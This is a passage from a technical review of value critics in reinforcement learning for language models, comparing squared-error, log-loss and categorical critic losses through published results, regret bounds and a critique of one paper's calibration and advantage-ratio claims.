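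Shan and colleagues' own method, Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC), uses a critic that reasons in text and then writes a whole number from 0 to 10, which they divide by 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average success rate. The critic first imitates reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-5, and then learns by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R_v = 1-(r-\hat{v})^2$$

where $r$ is the outcome and $\hat{v}$ is the prediction. This is squared error turned into a reward. For the half-written solution, predictions of 0.2 and 0.3 both earn 0.81 on average, while a prediction of 0 earns 0.75. The critic can therefore learn probabilities from single outcomes, whereas the text-writing critic in *Trust the Critic More*, which learns by next-token prediction, needs averaged ones.

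| Test | One-pass critic | GenAC critic |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, problems like those in training | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| Squared error, MATH-500 | 0.131 | 0.080 |
| Squared error, AIME 2024 | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| Squared error, GPQA science questions | 0.058 | 0.030 |
| Picks the better of 2 next steps | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| Picks the best of 8 next steps | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Guessing would pick the best step 50 percent and 12.5 percent of the time. GenAC's error also fell as the critic grew, and it varied less between seeds. But reasoning alone was not enough. GPT-5, prompted with the same facts about the policy, had an error of 0.129, because a strong general model hasn't learned how often this particular policy succeeds.

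Both critics aim to minimize squared error, so the choice of loss can't explain the gap between them. Besides reasoning, GenAC's critic also differs in having a bounded output and in scoring segments of about 120 tokens instead of single tokens. Testing a bounded one-pass critic, or a text critic that answers without reasoning, would separate these effects.

The gain in policy training was small. After 200 steps, GenAC averaged 51.9 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.9 percent over three runs for PPO with Yuan and colleagues' value pretraining and 50.0 percent for GRPO. GenAC had only one run, and its whole lead over PPO with value pretraining comes from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. It also used about 2.1 times as much compute per step as PPO.

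### Following a value that changes

The value changes along a response, and it changes again whenever training updates the policy. *TPPO*, short for Tracking-Value PPO, deals with the changes along a response. Wang and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show that each token changes the log-odds of success by

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})}-\log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)}=\log\frac{P(a_t\mid s_t,\ \text{success})}{P(a_t\mid s_t,\ \text{failure})}$$

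If a step raises a half-written solution's value from 0.25 to 0.5, the odds of success go from 1:3 to 1:1. The step must therefore be three times as common in successful attempts as in failed ones. The critic outputs a change in log-odds for each token, adds up the changes so far and passes the total through a sigmoid. Each output affects every later prediction, so its gradient combines the errors of all those predictions.

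With the policy fixed, this critic got the direction of a change right 52.7 percent of the time, about 2 points more often than ordinary critics with either squared error or log loss. The new structure therefore helped more than the choice between those losses, but its result is still close to chance. Yet in full training, the new critic raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 37.5 to 45.9 percent. A gain that large probably has other causes too, such as steadier policy updates.

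Wang and colleagues also report that their critic's advantages had the correct sign 15 to 20 points more often than PPO's at the last four checkpoints. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because at $\lambda = 1$ any prediction between 0 and 1 gives a success a positive advantage and a failure a negative one. The sign can be counted as wrong only if the reference advantage is exactly zero, which happens when all the sampled continuations end the same way as the response. PPO's policy seems to have produced more of these prefixes, where the outcome was already decided. At step 400, the estimated value changed between neighbouring points in the text 67.3 percent of the time for the new method and 47.5 percent for PPO. This gap of 19.8 points almost equals the reported 19.9-point gain in sign accuracy.

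The effect of the loss also depends on the critic's structure, since the running-total critic did badly with squared error. A ranking of losses on ordinary critics may therefore not hold for other designs.

Hou and colleagues deal with changes in the policy. Their method, single-rollout asynchronous optimization (SAO), trains on one response per prompt as soon as the response finishes. They updated the critic twice per policy update and froze its attention layers, which had been producing very large gradients. When they trained all the layers instead, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 97.3 to 90.6 percent, but accuracy on BeyondAIME, a harder test, barely changed.

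In a simulated writing task, the style that earned the reward changed twice during training. The policy recovered faster when its baseline was a critic than when it was the average of the last 128 rewards, because that average still included rewards for the old style.

SAO used squared error throughout, so its results show that a critic can follow a changing policy without a new loss, though the loss may still affect how fast it follows. In Farebrother and colleagues' image test, networks trained to predict bins adapted better to changing targets than networks trained with squared error. A categorical critic might therefore need only one update where SAO needs two, but Hou and colleagues did not test a categorical critic.

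### Critics that add noise

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence in *VinePPO* that a critic that appears to be training well can still judge steps poorly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with PPO and estimated the true value of each step from 256 continuations. The share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of these estimates started low and rose to only 65 percent. For most of training, the critic picked the best of five next steps sampled from the same prefix about as often as chance.

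Yet the critics' explained variance was 0.7 to 0.9 across their tasks. Both results are possible because the chance of success varies much more between problems than between steps within a solution. Suppose the policy solves half the problems 95 percent of the time and the other half 5 percent of the time. A critic that predicts the right rate for each problem, without using the solution, has an explained variance of 0.81.

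Squared error and log loss both fall a lot when the critic learns which problems are hard, but only a little when it learns which steps matter. A ranking loss that compares steps from the same prefix targets this weakness directly. Kazemnejad and colleagues instead removed the critic and estimated each step's value from nine fresh continuations. Each iteration took up to twice as long for this model, but training reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took. Better values therefore do improve the policy. The comparison doesn't show whether a better loss could have produced such values, because the critic used only PPO's clipped squared error.

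Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, worked out when a critic is worse than no critic. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the return minus a baseline, which can be the critic's prediction or simply the average return in the batch. Measured against observed returns, the critic's explained variance is

$$\mathrm{EV}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{value}}-\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{value}}+\sigma^2_{\text{chance}}}$$

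where $\sigma^2_{\text{value}}$ is the variance of the true values, $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the variance of the critic's errors, and $\sigma^2_{\text{chance}}$ is the variance due to chance in the outcomes. The average ignores real differences between prefixes, while the critic adds its own errors. At an explained variance of zero, the two baselines are equally noisy.

Suppose half the prefixes have a value of 0.25 and half have 0.75. The variance of the values is then 0.0625, and the chance variance is 0.1875. If the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, its explained variance is -0.11. The advantages have a variance of 0.28 when computed with the critic and 0.25 when computed with the average, so training would be better without the critic.

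Explained Variance Policy Optimization (EVPO) checks this for each batch, uses the critic when the explained variance is above zero and uses the average otherwise. A weighted mixture of the two would be better in theory, but the right weights depend on the unknown true values. Pan and colleagues report these success rates in percent:

| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 31.4 | 15.6 | 60.4 |
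| FrozenLake, a grid with slippery moves | 61.1 | 23.4 | 68.4 |
| WebShop, online shopping | 25.2 | 14.3 | 30.3 |
| Mathematics | 37.3 | 37.9 | 41.6 |

Each figure is the best validation score during training, measured on only 32 problems, so the smaller differences are uncertain. In a more direct test, the policy got steadily worse as more random noise was added to a trained critic's outputs.

The switch can still keep a bad critic, because constant errors don't affect explained variance. If the critic's errors in the example had a standard deviation of 0.2 and its predictions were also 0.35 too high, its explained variance would be +0.09. But the mean squared advantage would be 0.35 with the critic and 0.25 with the average, unless training also subtracts the batch's mean advantage. A calibrated critic avoids this problem, so a loss that improves calibration could make the switch more reliable.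 EVPO's critic used only squared error.

Averaging several critics is another way to reduce the noise. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) trained two small critics with squared error and averaged their predictions. Two critics that started from the same model and saw the same data made nearly identical errors, so averaging them helped little. Giving each critic half of the responses to every prompt made their errors differ. If the errors were independent, averaging would halve their variance, which in the example would raise the explained variance from -0.11 to +0.07.

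A single 1.7-billion-parameter critic could not reliably guide a 14-billion-parameter policy, but two of them could. Two 4-billion-parameter critics beat GRPO by about 3 points on average. The full method also skips policy updates at the 20 percent of tokens where the critics agree most, so averaging the critics doesn't account for the whole gain.

Liu and colleagues found that larger critics produced better policies, which is hard to reconcile with the flat errors that Shan and colleagues measured. The experiments differ in too many ways to settle the question. Shan and colleagues measured prediction error on a fixed policy, while Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of a policy trained alongside its critics.

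### What a group baseline gives up

GRPO avoids these problems by using the average reward of a group of responses as its baseline instead of a critic. Shan and colleagues estimate that it uses about 0.6 times as much compute per step as PPO. But GRPO doesn't assign credit to individual tokens, and a group whose responses all succeed or all fail provides no training signal. Training must also wait for the slowest response in each group. With 128 responses per batch, Hou and colleagues' GRPO runs covered 16 prompts, while SAO covered 128.

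With the same safeguard against outdated responses, SAO scored 97.3 percent on AIME 2025 and GRPO scored 93.5 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, they scored 29.8 and 27.0 percent. But single-response training doesn't always need a critic. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the batch's average reward as the baseline and kept a 1.5-billion-parameter model stable for 6,000 updates. It also needed a limit on policy changes and a loss that averages over each response, since common alternatives to its baseline made training worse or unstable.

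*Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced SAO, a critic-based method, without its value pretraining. On single-turn mathematics, SAO trailed GRPO by 11.1 points after 200 steps and by 1.7 after 500. When the model could run Python code during a solution, SAO trailed by 6.0 points after 100 steps but led by 1.4 after 500. A critic seems more useful when a response contains many separate decisions, provided the critic has time to learn.

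Bai and colleagues therefore begin with group baselines and switch to the critic once it predicts well enough. Until then, the critic learns to predict each return minus the group's average, so it can't reduce its loss just by recognizing hard problems.

Bai and colleagues' unpretrained critic also had a fault that a different output or loss could fix. Its squared error was about 1.5 when policy training began on the Python task. Average squared error cannot exceed 1 if predictions and returns both lie between 0 and 1, so many predictions must have been far outside that range. A sigmoid with log loss would prevent this, as would squared error with the bounded output from *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. Bai and colleagues tested neither, so part of the early lead they found for GRPO may come from the critic's unbounded output.

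## Regret bounds: does the loss change which actions are chosen?

When a system takes the highest-scoring of several next steps, prediction errors matter only if they change which step it takes. Learning theory measures the harm as regret, which is the return of the best policy minus that of the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest predicted value.

Suppose the half-written solution has two possible next steps, with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. A model that predicts 0.9 and 0.1 is off by 0.4 and 0.15, but it picks the better step and has no regret. Predictions of 0.37 and 0.38 are each off by only 0.13, yet they lead the model to pick the worse step, for a regret of 0.25.

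### From prediction error to regret

Let $q(s,a)$ be the true value of taking action $a$ after prefix $s$, and $f(s,a)$ the predicted value. If $a^*$ is the best action and $\hat a$ is the greedy one, the loss from choosing $\hat a$ is

$$q(s,a^*)-q(s,\hat a)=\big[q(s,a^*)-f(s,a^*)\big]+\big[f(s,a^*)-f(s,\hat a)\big]+\big[f(s,\hat a)-q(s,\hat a)\big]$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat a$ has the highest prediction. Dropping it and averaging over prefixes gives

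$$\text{Regret}\le \mathbb{E}\,|q(s,a^*)-f(s,a^*)|+\mathbb{E}\,|q(s,\hat a)-f(s,\hat a)|$$

Regret is therefore at most the sum of two mean absolute errors. Mean absolute error is never larger than root mean squared error on the same predictions, so low squared error guarantees low regret.

Two steps in this argument can loosen the bound. Dropping the middle bracket barely loosens it for the model that predicted 0.37 and 0.38, where the bound is 0.26 and the regret is 0.25. For the model that predicted 0.9 and 0.1, the bound is 0.8 and the regret is zero. Moving from absolute to squared error can loosen the bound even more. If a model is off by 0.5 on one prefix in 100 and exact on the rest, its mean absolute error is 0.005 and its root mean squared error is 0.05.

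The second gap affects how much data a model needs. With $n$ training examples, the standard bound on the mean squared error shrinks like $1/n$, so the bound on regret shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Cutting the regret bound tenfold therefore takes 100 times as much data, instead of the ten times it would take at a rate of $1/n$.

### Log loss when the best policy rarely fails

Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits*, showed that log loss can reach the faster rate. They studied problems with a single decision, in which each action has a cost between 0 and 1. For a right-or-wrong task, the average cost is the failure rate. In the simplest version, the data show the cost of all $A$ actions in each context, and the learner picks from a finite set $\mathcal F$ of candidate models, one of which is exactly right. If $L^*$ is the best policy's average cost, the regret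 after training with log loss is, up to constants and with high probability, at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{L^*A\log|\mathcal F|}{n}}+\frac{A\log|\mathcal F|}{n}$$

When $L^*$ is around $1/n$ or less, both terms are of order $1/n$. Foster and Krishnamurthy also proved that squared error can't match this.

Their proof avoids the loose step from absolute to squared error. With $f$ and $q$ now standing for predicted and true costs, it uses

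$$\mathbb{E}|f-q|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f+q]\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(f-q)^2}{f+q}\right]}$$

The first factor is small when costs are small. The second divides each squared error by the size of the costs, so an error of 0.01 counts more when the true cost is 0.01 than when it is 0.5. Log loss weights errors in a similar way, and training on it reduces the second factor at a rate of $1/n$. Squared error ignores the size of the cost, so the noisiest context can dominate the fit even if it is rare.

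Ayoub and colleagues illustrate this in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* with an example that has two contexts and two candidate models. With 10,000 training examples, the numbers are:

| Context | Share of examples | Return | True model | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 99.99% | Always 0.99995 | 0.99995 | 0.99662 |
| Rare | 0.01% | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.5 | 0 |

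In about 18 percent of data sets, the rare context appears exactly once and returns 0. The wrong model fits that example perfectly, while the true model has a squared error of 0.25. On the 9,999 common examples, the wrong model's squared errors add up to 0.11. That one rare example is therefore enough to make squared error select the wrong model. Log loss selects the true model, whose loss is 0.69 higher on the rare example but about 31 lower in total on the common ones.

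This example shows a bad fit but has no actions to choose between. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2024) simplifies an example by Foster and Krishnamurthy in which the same effect changes which action is chosen. With 10,000 examples, the better action in the common context fails with probability 0.0000125, and the alternative always has a cost of 0.00125. The wrong model predicts a cost of 0.0025 for the better action, so the greedy policy chooses the alternative. Squared error selects this model at least 10 percent of the time, and the resulting regret is about 20 times the best policy's cost.

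### Controlling absolute error without training on it

*Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* concludes that mean absolute error is the better quantity to control because it is closer to regret. Suppose a model is exact on the common context and predicts 0 on the rare one. Its mean absolute error is 0.00005, while its root mean squared error is 0.005, a hundred times larger. A bad choice in the rare context can add at most 0.0001 to the regret, so root mean squared error greatly overstates the possible regret.

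Training on absolute error would still be a mistake. The bound depends on the distance between the prediction and the true mean, but the training data contain only individual outcomes, and the median minimizes absolute error on those. Two steps with success probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 both have a median outcome of 0, so the model would predict 0 for both and the greedy policy would have no basis for choosing the better one. With partial credit, it could choose the worse step. A step that always earns 0.3 has a higher median than one that earns 1 with probability 0.45 and 0 otherwise, but choosing it loses 0.15 on average.

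Log loss has its minimum at the mean, and the mean absolute error of a model trained with it falls at the faster rate when the best policy nearly always succeeds. It isn't a general substitute for absolute error, because for values near 0.5 it weights errors almost evenly, as squared error does.

### Several decisions in a row

Ayoub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to sequences of decisions learned from a fixed data set. They used fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly trains a value model on bootstrapped targets. Each target is the observed cost plus the discounted cost of the next action that currently looks cheapest. Their only change to the method was to replace squared error with log loss. After $k$ rounds, the regret is at most of order

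$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v^*CN}{n}}+\frac{CN}{(1-\gamma)^2n}+\gamma^k\right)$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $v^*$ is the best policy's expected cost, $N$ grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate models, and $C$ is larger when the data cover fewer of the situations that a policy could reach.

Bootstrapping requires a stronger assumption than that one of the candidate models is right. If we compute the ideal targets from any candidate, even a bad one, the result must also be a candidate. Otherwise, errors from one round can carry over into the next.

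The bound also multiplies the $1/n$ term by $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, which is 100 million when $\gamma=0.99$. Language-model training usually sets $\gamma$ to 1, where this bound doesn't apply. Wang, Kallus and Sun prove versions for a fixed number of decisions $H$, in which the $1/n$ term for log loss grows with $H^2$. For a 1,000-token response, $H^2$ is a million if each token is a decision, but 100 if the response is divided into ten reasoning steps and each step is a decision. Actual regret may be far below these bounds, but they guarantee little for long responses.

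### Small variance

Wang, Kallus and Sun also analyse distributional maximum likelihood, which trains a model to give high probability to the returns that actually occur. They compare how regret shrinks under each loss:

| Loss | Worst case | Best policy's cost near zero | Variance near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Log loss | $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/n$ | $1/\sqrt n$ |
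| Distributional maximum likelihood | $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/n$ | $1/n$ |

Log loss can fall short in the last column. Suppose the common context in the two-context example always returns exactly 0.5, and the wrong model predicts 0.49667 there. When the single rare example returns 0, the true model still loses 0.69 on it but now gains only about 0.22 on the common examples, so log loss selects the wrong model too. A distributional model can learn that the common context always returns exactly 0.5. If the wrong model reaches its lower mean by giving a return of 0 a probability of 0.67 percent, its loss on the common examples is about 67 higher than the true model's, and maximum likelihood rejects it.

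The entry for maximum likelihood needs a qualification, because the bound for the plain method depends on the variance of the learned policy as well as that of the best one. Suppose one action always costs 0.5 and another is a gamble that costs slightly more on average. With an unlucky sample, a distributional model may choose the gamble, as may one trained with log loss. For learning from fixed data, Wang, Kallus and Sun give a cautious variant that scores each policy by the highest cost consistent with the data. Its bound depends only on the variance of the policy that the learned one is compared with, such as the best policy.

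Distributional learning also requires the candidate models to include the true distribution of returns, not just its mean. It may not be the only way to get the faster rate, since *Second-Order Bounds for [0,1]-Valued Regression via Betting Loss* (2025) proposes a loss that adapts to the variance without modelling it. For contextual bandits, a modified form of least squares also has a bound that depends on the variance, so the negative result applies to plain squared error and not to every method that predicts only the mean.

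### Right-or-wrong rewards

When the return is 1 or 0, log loss is distributional maximum likelihood, so the last row of the table applies to it. The relevant variance is the average of $p(1-p)$ over problems, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on each problem. This average can be small even when the overall success rate is 50 percent. If both the best and the learned policy solve half the problems 99 percent of the time and the other half 1 percent of the time, the average variance is 0.0099, compared with 0.25 if they solve every problem 50 percent of the time. The leading term of the bound is then about one fifth as large.

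The variance is also small when nearly every attempt fails, as on very hard problems. Ayoub and colleagues consider bounds for low-return problems "somewhat vacuous", because if the best policy succeeds 1 percent of the time, no policy can have a regret above 0.01. But a regret of 0.01 would mean losing the best policy's entire return. With 10,000 examples and constants ignored, the variance term is about 0.001, a tenth of that return, while the $1/\sqrt n$ guarantee for squared error is 0.01, the largest regret possible. The advantage on hard problems may therefore be real in relative terms, although the constants in Foster and Krishnamurthy's theorem, 16 and 68, mean a useful guarantee would need far more data.

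### Experiments with simple models

Linear models are useful for testing the theory because any difference between losses is unlikely to come from a network's learned features. On a benchmark of more than 500 data sets, Foster and Krishnamurthy found that log loss brought most of their new algorithm's improvement, and that the algorithm did especially well where the best policy's cost was low. However, they paired log loss with a generalized linear model, which passes a linear score through a further function, and squared error with a plain linear one. Part of the gain could therefore come from that function rather than from the loss.

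Ayoub and colleagues' 2024 experiments used the same sigmoid output for log loss and squared error. In one task, an underpowered car had to reach a hilltop within 800 steps. The data came from 30,000 random attempts, of which 1, 5 or 30 succeeded. Log loss produced a near-optimal policy from a single success, while squared error needed more successes and more data. But squared error with a sigmoid is harder to minimize, and the optimizer wasn't guaranteed to find the best fit, so the saturation problem may partly explain the result.

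C51 had clearly beaten squared error on the Atari games Seaquest and Asterix. Log loss matched C51 on Seaquest, but on Asterix it did about as well as squared error, and both did worse than C51.

In the experiment in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, all three fitting methods reliably find the minimum, which removes the optimization problem. The task was to keep an inverted pendulum upright for 3,000 steps, after training on random attempts that usually failed within about six steps. With a small set of features, log loss and a categorical cross-entropy had lower failure rates than squared error. With a larger set, all three did about equally well, though learning was fastest with log loss. The categorical loss was sensitive to the number and spacing of its bins.

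This pattern fits the theory. A model flexible enough to fit every input separately predicts each input's average outcome under either loss, so the losses lead to different predictions only when the model has to trade errors on some inputs against errors on others. But the squared-error model apparently had a linear output, so the bound on the output is again a possible cause.

Earlier work had found no such advantage. Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a linear distributional critic can have the same mean predictions as an ordinary critic after every update. The proof assumes the loss is a squared distance between cumulative distributions, so it doesn't cover cross-entropy. In their experiments on two control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a jointed pendulum, a linear critic trained with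 squared error learned faster than a linear version of C51. With few features, the distributional critics did poorly while squared error still worked, which is the opposite of the later pendulum result. C51 generally did better only when the critic was a neural network.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Lyle and colleagues trained online with small gradient steps and tested C51 rather than log loss. Ayoub and colleagues fitted a fixed data set to convergence, on a task where some policy never fails, which is the case where their theory predicts an advantage for log loss.

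### The gap between a greedy policy and PPO

PPO doesn't choose actions greedily from its critic. At $\lambda=1$ the critic is only a baseline, for which squared error is the right measure, so the argument for controlling absolute error doesn't apply. At a smaller $\lambda$ the critic's errors can change what the policy learns, but PPO still makes small changes to the policy instead of switching to the highest-scoring action.

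The assumptions about the model are also hard to check for a large network. A critic that pools evidence across similar prefixes may well have to make the kind of trade-off on which the losses differ. But the theorems assume that training finds the best candidate under each loss, whereas a critic in PPO takes a few gradient steps on each batch while its targets keep changing. Differences in how easy the losses are to optimize, such as the bounded gradients that *XQC* (2025) uses to explain the success of cross-entropy, could outweigh the differences in regret.

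The theory fits better when a system scores alternative steps and acts on the comparison, as Direct Advantage Policy Optimization does.

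## Calibration under one training recipe

The regret bounds assume that training finds the best-fitting model, but a PPO critic is rarely trained long enough to reach it. *Start Classifying*, published in August 2026, compares the losses in real training runs. It used one PPO recipe, changed only the critic's output layer and loss, and checked the critics' predictions against measured success rates.

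### The recipe and the scores

The main runs trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards. The policy generated 16 responses to each problem. Every critic started from the same pretrained model as the policy and trained alone for 30 steps before policy training began. $\lambda$ was 1 throughout, so every critic learned directly from the observed outcomes.

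The squared-error critic had a linear output. The HL-Gauss critic had 101 bins between -0.1 and 1.1 and a $\sigma$ of 0.009, about three quarters of a bin width. Extending the bins past 0 and 1 removes nearly all of HL-Gauss's bias at those two values. Two more critics used the same bins, one with one-hot targets and the other with two-hot targets. A Bernoulli critic had two bins, for success and failure.

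The scores in the table are averages over five competition tests. The last column, usually called pass@256, is the percentage of problems with at least one right answer in 256 attempts.

| Critic | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 4.62 | 40.74 |
| DAPO (no critic) | 16.00 | 42.34 |
| Squared error | 15.88 | 38.48 |
| Bernoulli, two bins | 15.50 | 45.67 |
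| One-hot | 14.86 | 43.55 |
| Two-hot | 17.55 | 45.00 |
| HL-Gauss | 18.74 | 48.06 |

HL-Gauss scored 2.86 points higher than squared error on average accuracy and 9.58 points higher on pass@256. The second gap is larger partly because pass@256 magnifies small changes on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 23 percent chance of at least one success in 256. If that rate rises to three in 1,000, average accuracy on the problem rises by only 0.2 points, but the chance of at least one success rises to 54 percent.

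All four cross-entropy critics beat squared error by at least 5 points on pass@256, and the policy trained with squared error scored slightly below the untrained model. Only two-hot and HL-Gauss beat it on average accuracy, so the evidence for cross-entropy in general is stronger for rare successes than for average accuracy.

The paper repeated the comparison between squared error and HL-Gauss in three other settings:

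| Policy and task | Squared error | HL-Gauss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 15.33 | 17.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics with a code tool | 37.45 | 39.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, questions answered by searching | 44.91 | 47.13 |

For Qwen3, pass@256 also rose, from 53.40 to 57.13. With the code tool, nearly all of the gain came from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose by 3.2 points, compared with 0.2 on AIME 2024. With search, there were gains on all seven question sets, and the largest, 5.6 points on Bamboogle, made up about a third of the total.

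### One run per critic

*Start Classifying* reports no repeated seeds and no error bars. Sampling each problem 256 times measures a trained policy precisely, but it doesn't measure how much policies vary between training runs with the same loss. The number of samples is also unclear for some tests, because the results table lists 256 for all five, while an appendix lists 256 only for the two AIME tests and eight for "additional benchmarks".

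Comparing the one-hot and two-hot critics gives a hint of how much results vary between runs. Targets of 0 and 1 both lie very close to the centre of a bin. The one-hot critic puts all the weight on that bin, while the two-hot critic moves about 8 percent of it to a neighbouring bin. The critics therefore had almost the same task, but their policies differed by 2.69 points in average accuracy, nearly as much as HL-Gauss's lead over squared error. Either this small change in the targets matters a great deal, or much of the difference is random variation between runs.

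The results for $\sigma$ are also uneven. Average accuracy was 18.74 at 0.009, 17.00 at 0.012 and 16.48 at 0.024. The paper compared these settings on the same tests it used for the main results, so some of the lead of 2.86 points may come from picking the best of three. It concludes that narrower smoothing is better, but two-hot targets, which are narrower still, scored 17.55, higher than two of the three HL-Gauss runs. The best setting therefore lies in a small range, whereas on Atari, Farebrother and colleagues found that a wide range of $\sigma$ values beat two-hot targets across 13 games.

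Most of HL-Gauss's advantage over two-hot comes from AIME 2025, where it scored 23.80 and two-hot scored 19.20. On the other four tests, HL-Gauss led by an average of 0.3 points, though two-hot did better on AIME 2024 by 2.2 points.

The main result, that HL-Gauss beats squared error, is more certain than the size of the difference. HL-Gauss did better in all four pairs of runs, which would happen one time in 16 if the two losses were equally good. The individual tests also favor HL-Gauss, but they add less evidence than the same number of independent tests would, because every test in a pair measures the same two trained policies.

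The tool and search runs raise doubt about whether smoothing explains HL-Gauss's advantage. They used wider ranges (-1.1 to 2.2 for tool runs and -1.1 to 1.1 for search runs), but the paper lists the same 101 bins and the same $\sigma$ for them. If those settings are correct, $\sigma$ was only about 0.28 bin widths in the tool runs and 0.41 in the search runs. HL-Gauss still performed best in both, even though its targets were much closer to one-hot or two-hot than in the main runs.

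### Predicted and measured success rates

To measure calibration, the paper took 7,680 prefixes from four positions in each AIME 2024 response and estimated each prefix's true value from 256 continuations. HL-Gauss had a 19.4 percent lower Brier score and an 18.4 percent lower ECE than squared error. The largest calibration gap in any group of predictions was 0.30 with HL-Gauss and 0.42 with squared error.

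The difference was greatest on prefixes that were more likely to fail than succeed, where the Brier score was 0.296 with squared error and 0.121 with HL-Gauss, a 59 percent improvement. If these scores are mean squared distances from the measured success rates, the typical errors were 0.54 and 0.35, which are large given that the true values were all below 0.5. The overall improvement was 19.4 percent, so the improvement on the remaining prefixes must have been smaller than that.

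Seed-to-seed variation in other work gives a rough idea of how much of these gaps could be chance. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained step scorers for problems with images, using three seeds each. For their ordinary cross-entropy scorer, the standard deviation between seeds was 5 to 10 percent of the Brier score and 5 to 13 percent of the ECE. If PPO critics vary as much, the gap in Brier score between two single runs has a standard deviation of 7 to 14 percent, so a gap of 19.4 percent suggests a real difference but could still be partly chance.

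Qiao and colleagues also separate two sources of error. If a scorer $r$ learned from continuations by a policy $\pi_1$ and we test it on a policy $\pi_2$, then

$$r-V^{\pi_2}=\left(r-V^{\pi_1}\right)+\left(V^{\pi_1}-V^{\pi_2}\right)$$

The first bracketed term is the scorer's error, and the second is the real difference between the two policies. The scorer's errors scattered around zero when the policies matched and the problems were familiar, but its scores were too high when a weaker policy wrote the continuations.

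The same issue affects *Start Classifying*. Its two critics learned the values of two different policies, but the paper tested both on the same prefixes and doesn't state which policy generated the continuations. A critic could look worse only because the continuations came from the other policy. The bias is probably small on average, since the two policies solved similar shares of AIME 2024 attempts (34.3 and 35.2 percent).

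A more important limitation is that the AIME problems were not in the training set. Once their output layers have converged, both critics' average prediction on the training data should match the average outcome. A critic can therefore overestimate success on AIME by carrying over the success rate from easier problems. The squared-error critic's mean prediction on wrong AIME responses rose from 0.10 at step 30 to 0.60 at step 300, which is consistent with this explanation if the policy was solving more of its training problems over time. The measurements show that HL-Gauss transferred better to hard problems, but PPO computes its advantages on the training problems, where the two critics may have differed less.

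### Balanced advantages

*Start Classifying* links calibration to the policy through the advantages. With squared error, the mean advantage was 2.63 times as large in magnitude for wrong AIME 2024 responses as for right ones. With HL-Gauss, the means were -0.466 for wrong responses and +0.458 for right ones, a ratio of 1.02. The paper treats a ratio near one as a sign of a healthy learning signal.

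A calibrated critic doesn't generally produce equal advantages. If its errors average to zero, so do the advantages at $\lambda = 1$. Let $p$ be the success rate, and let $\bar A_+$ and $\bar A_-$ be the mean advantages of right and wrong responses. Then

$$p\,\bar A_+ + (1-p)\,\bar A_- = 0 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \frac{|\bar A_-|}{\bar A_+}=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For the half-written solution, the ratio should be one third. A ratio of one is right only when half of all attempts succeed.

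The measured success rates are not enough to tell whether 1.02 was the right ratio for HL-Gauss. Its policy succeeded on 35 percent of its AIME 2024 attempts. At that rate the correct ratio would be 0.54, but the paper left out problems that the policy always or never solved. If the policy solved 21 of the 30 problems at least once and none of them every time, its success rate on those 21 was 50 percent and 1.02 was about right. If it solved three of the 21 every time, its success rate on the other 18 was 42 percent and the ratio should have been 0.72.

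The same check makes it almost certain that the critic trained with squared error was too optimistic on AIME. Its ratio requires a 72 percent success rate, which is possible only if the policy solved no more than 14 of the 30 problems, but the policy solved 19 with 256 attempts.

Early in training, the ratio should have been well below one. The untrained model solved 10.7 percent of its AIME 2024 attempts, and the correct ratio at that success rate is 0.12, or somewhat higher excluding the problems it never solved. At step 30, the ratio was 0.134 for squared error and 0.337 for HL-Gauss, so squared error may well have been more accurate, even though its ratio was farther from one.

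Normalizing the advantages over a batch would change their ratio, because it subtracts the mean. The paper argues that normalization would not remove the asymmetry because it only shifts and rescales the advantages, but only the rescaling, which divides by the standard deviation, leaves the ratio alone. If half the responses in a batch are right, squared error's mean advantages of +0.227 and -0.597 average -0.185, and subtracting that turns them into +0.412 and -0.412. At any success rate $p$, subtracting the mean makes the batch's advantages sum to zero, which forces the ratio to $p/(1-p)$ for every critic.

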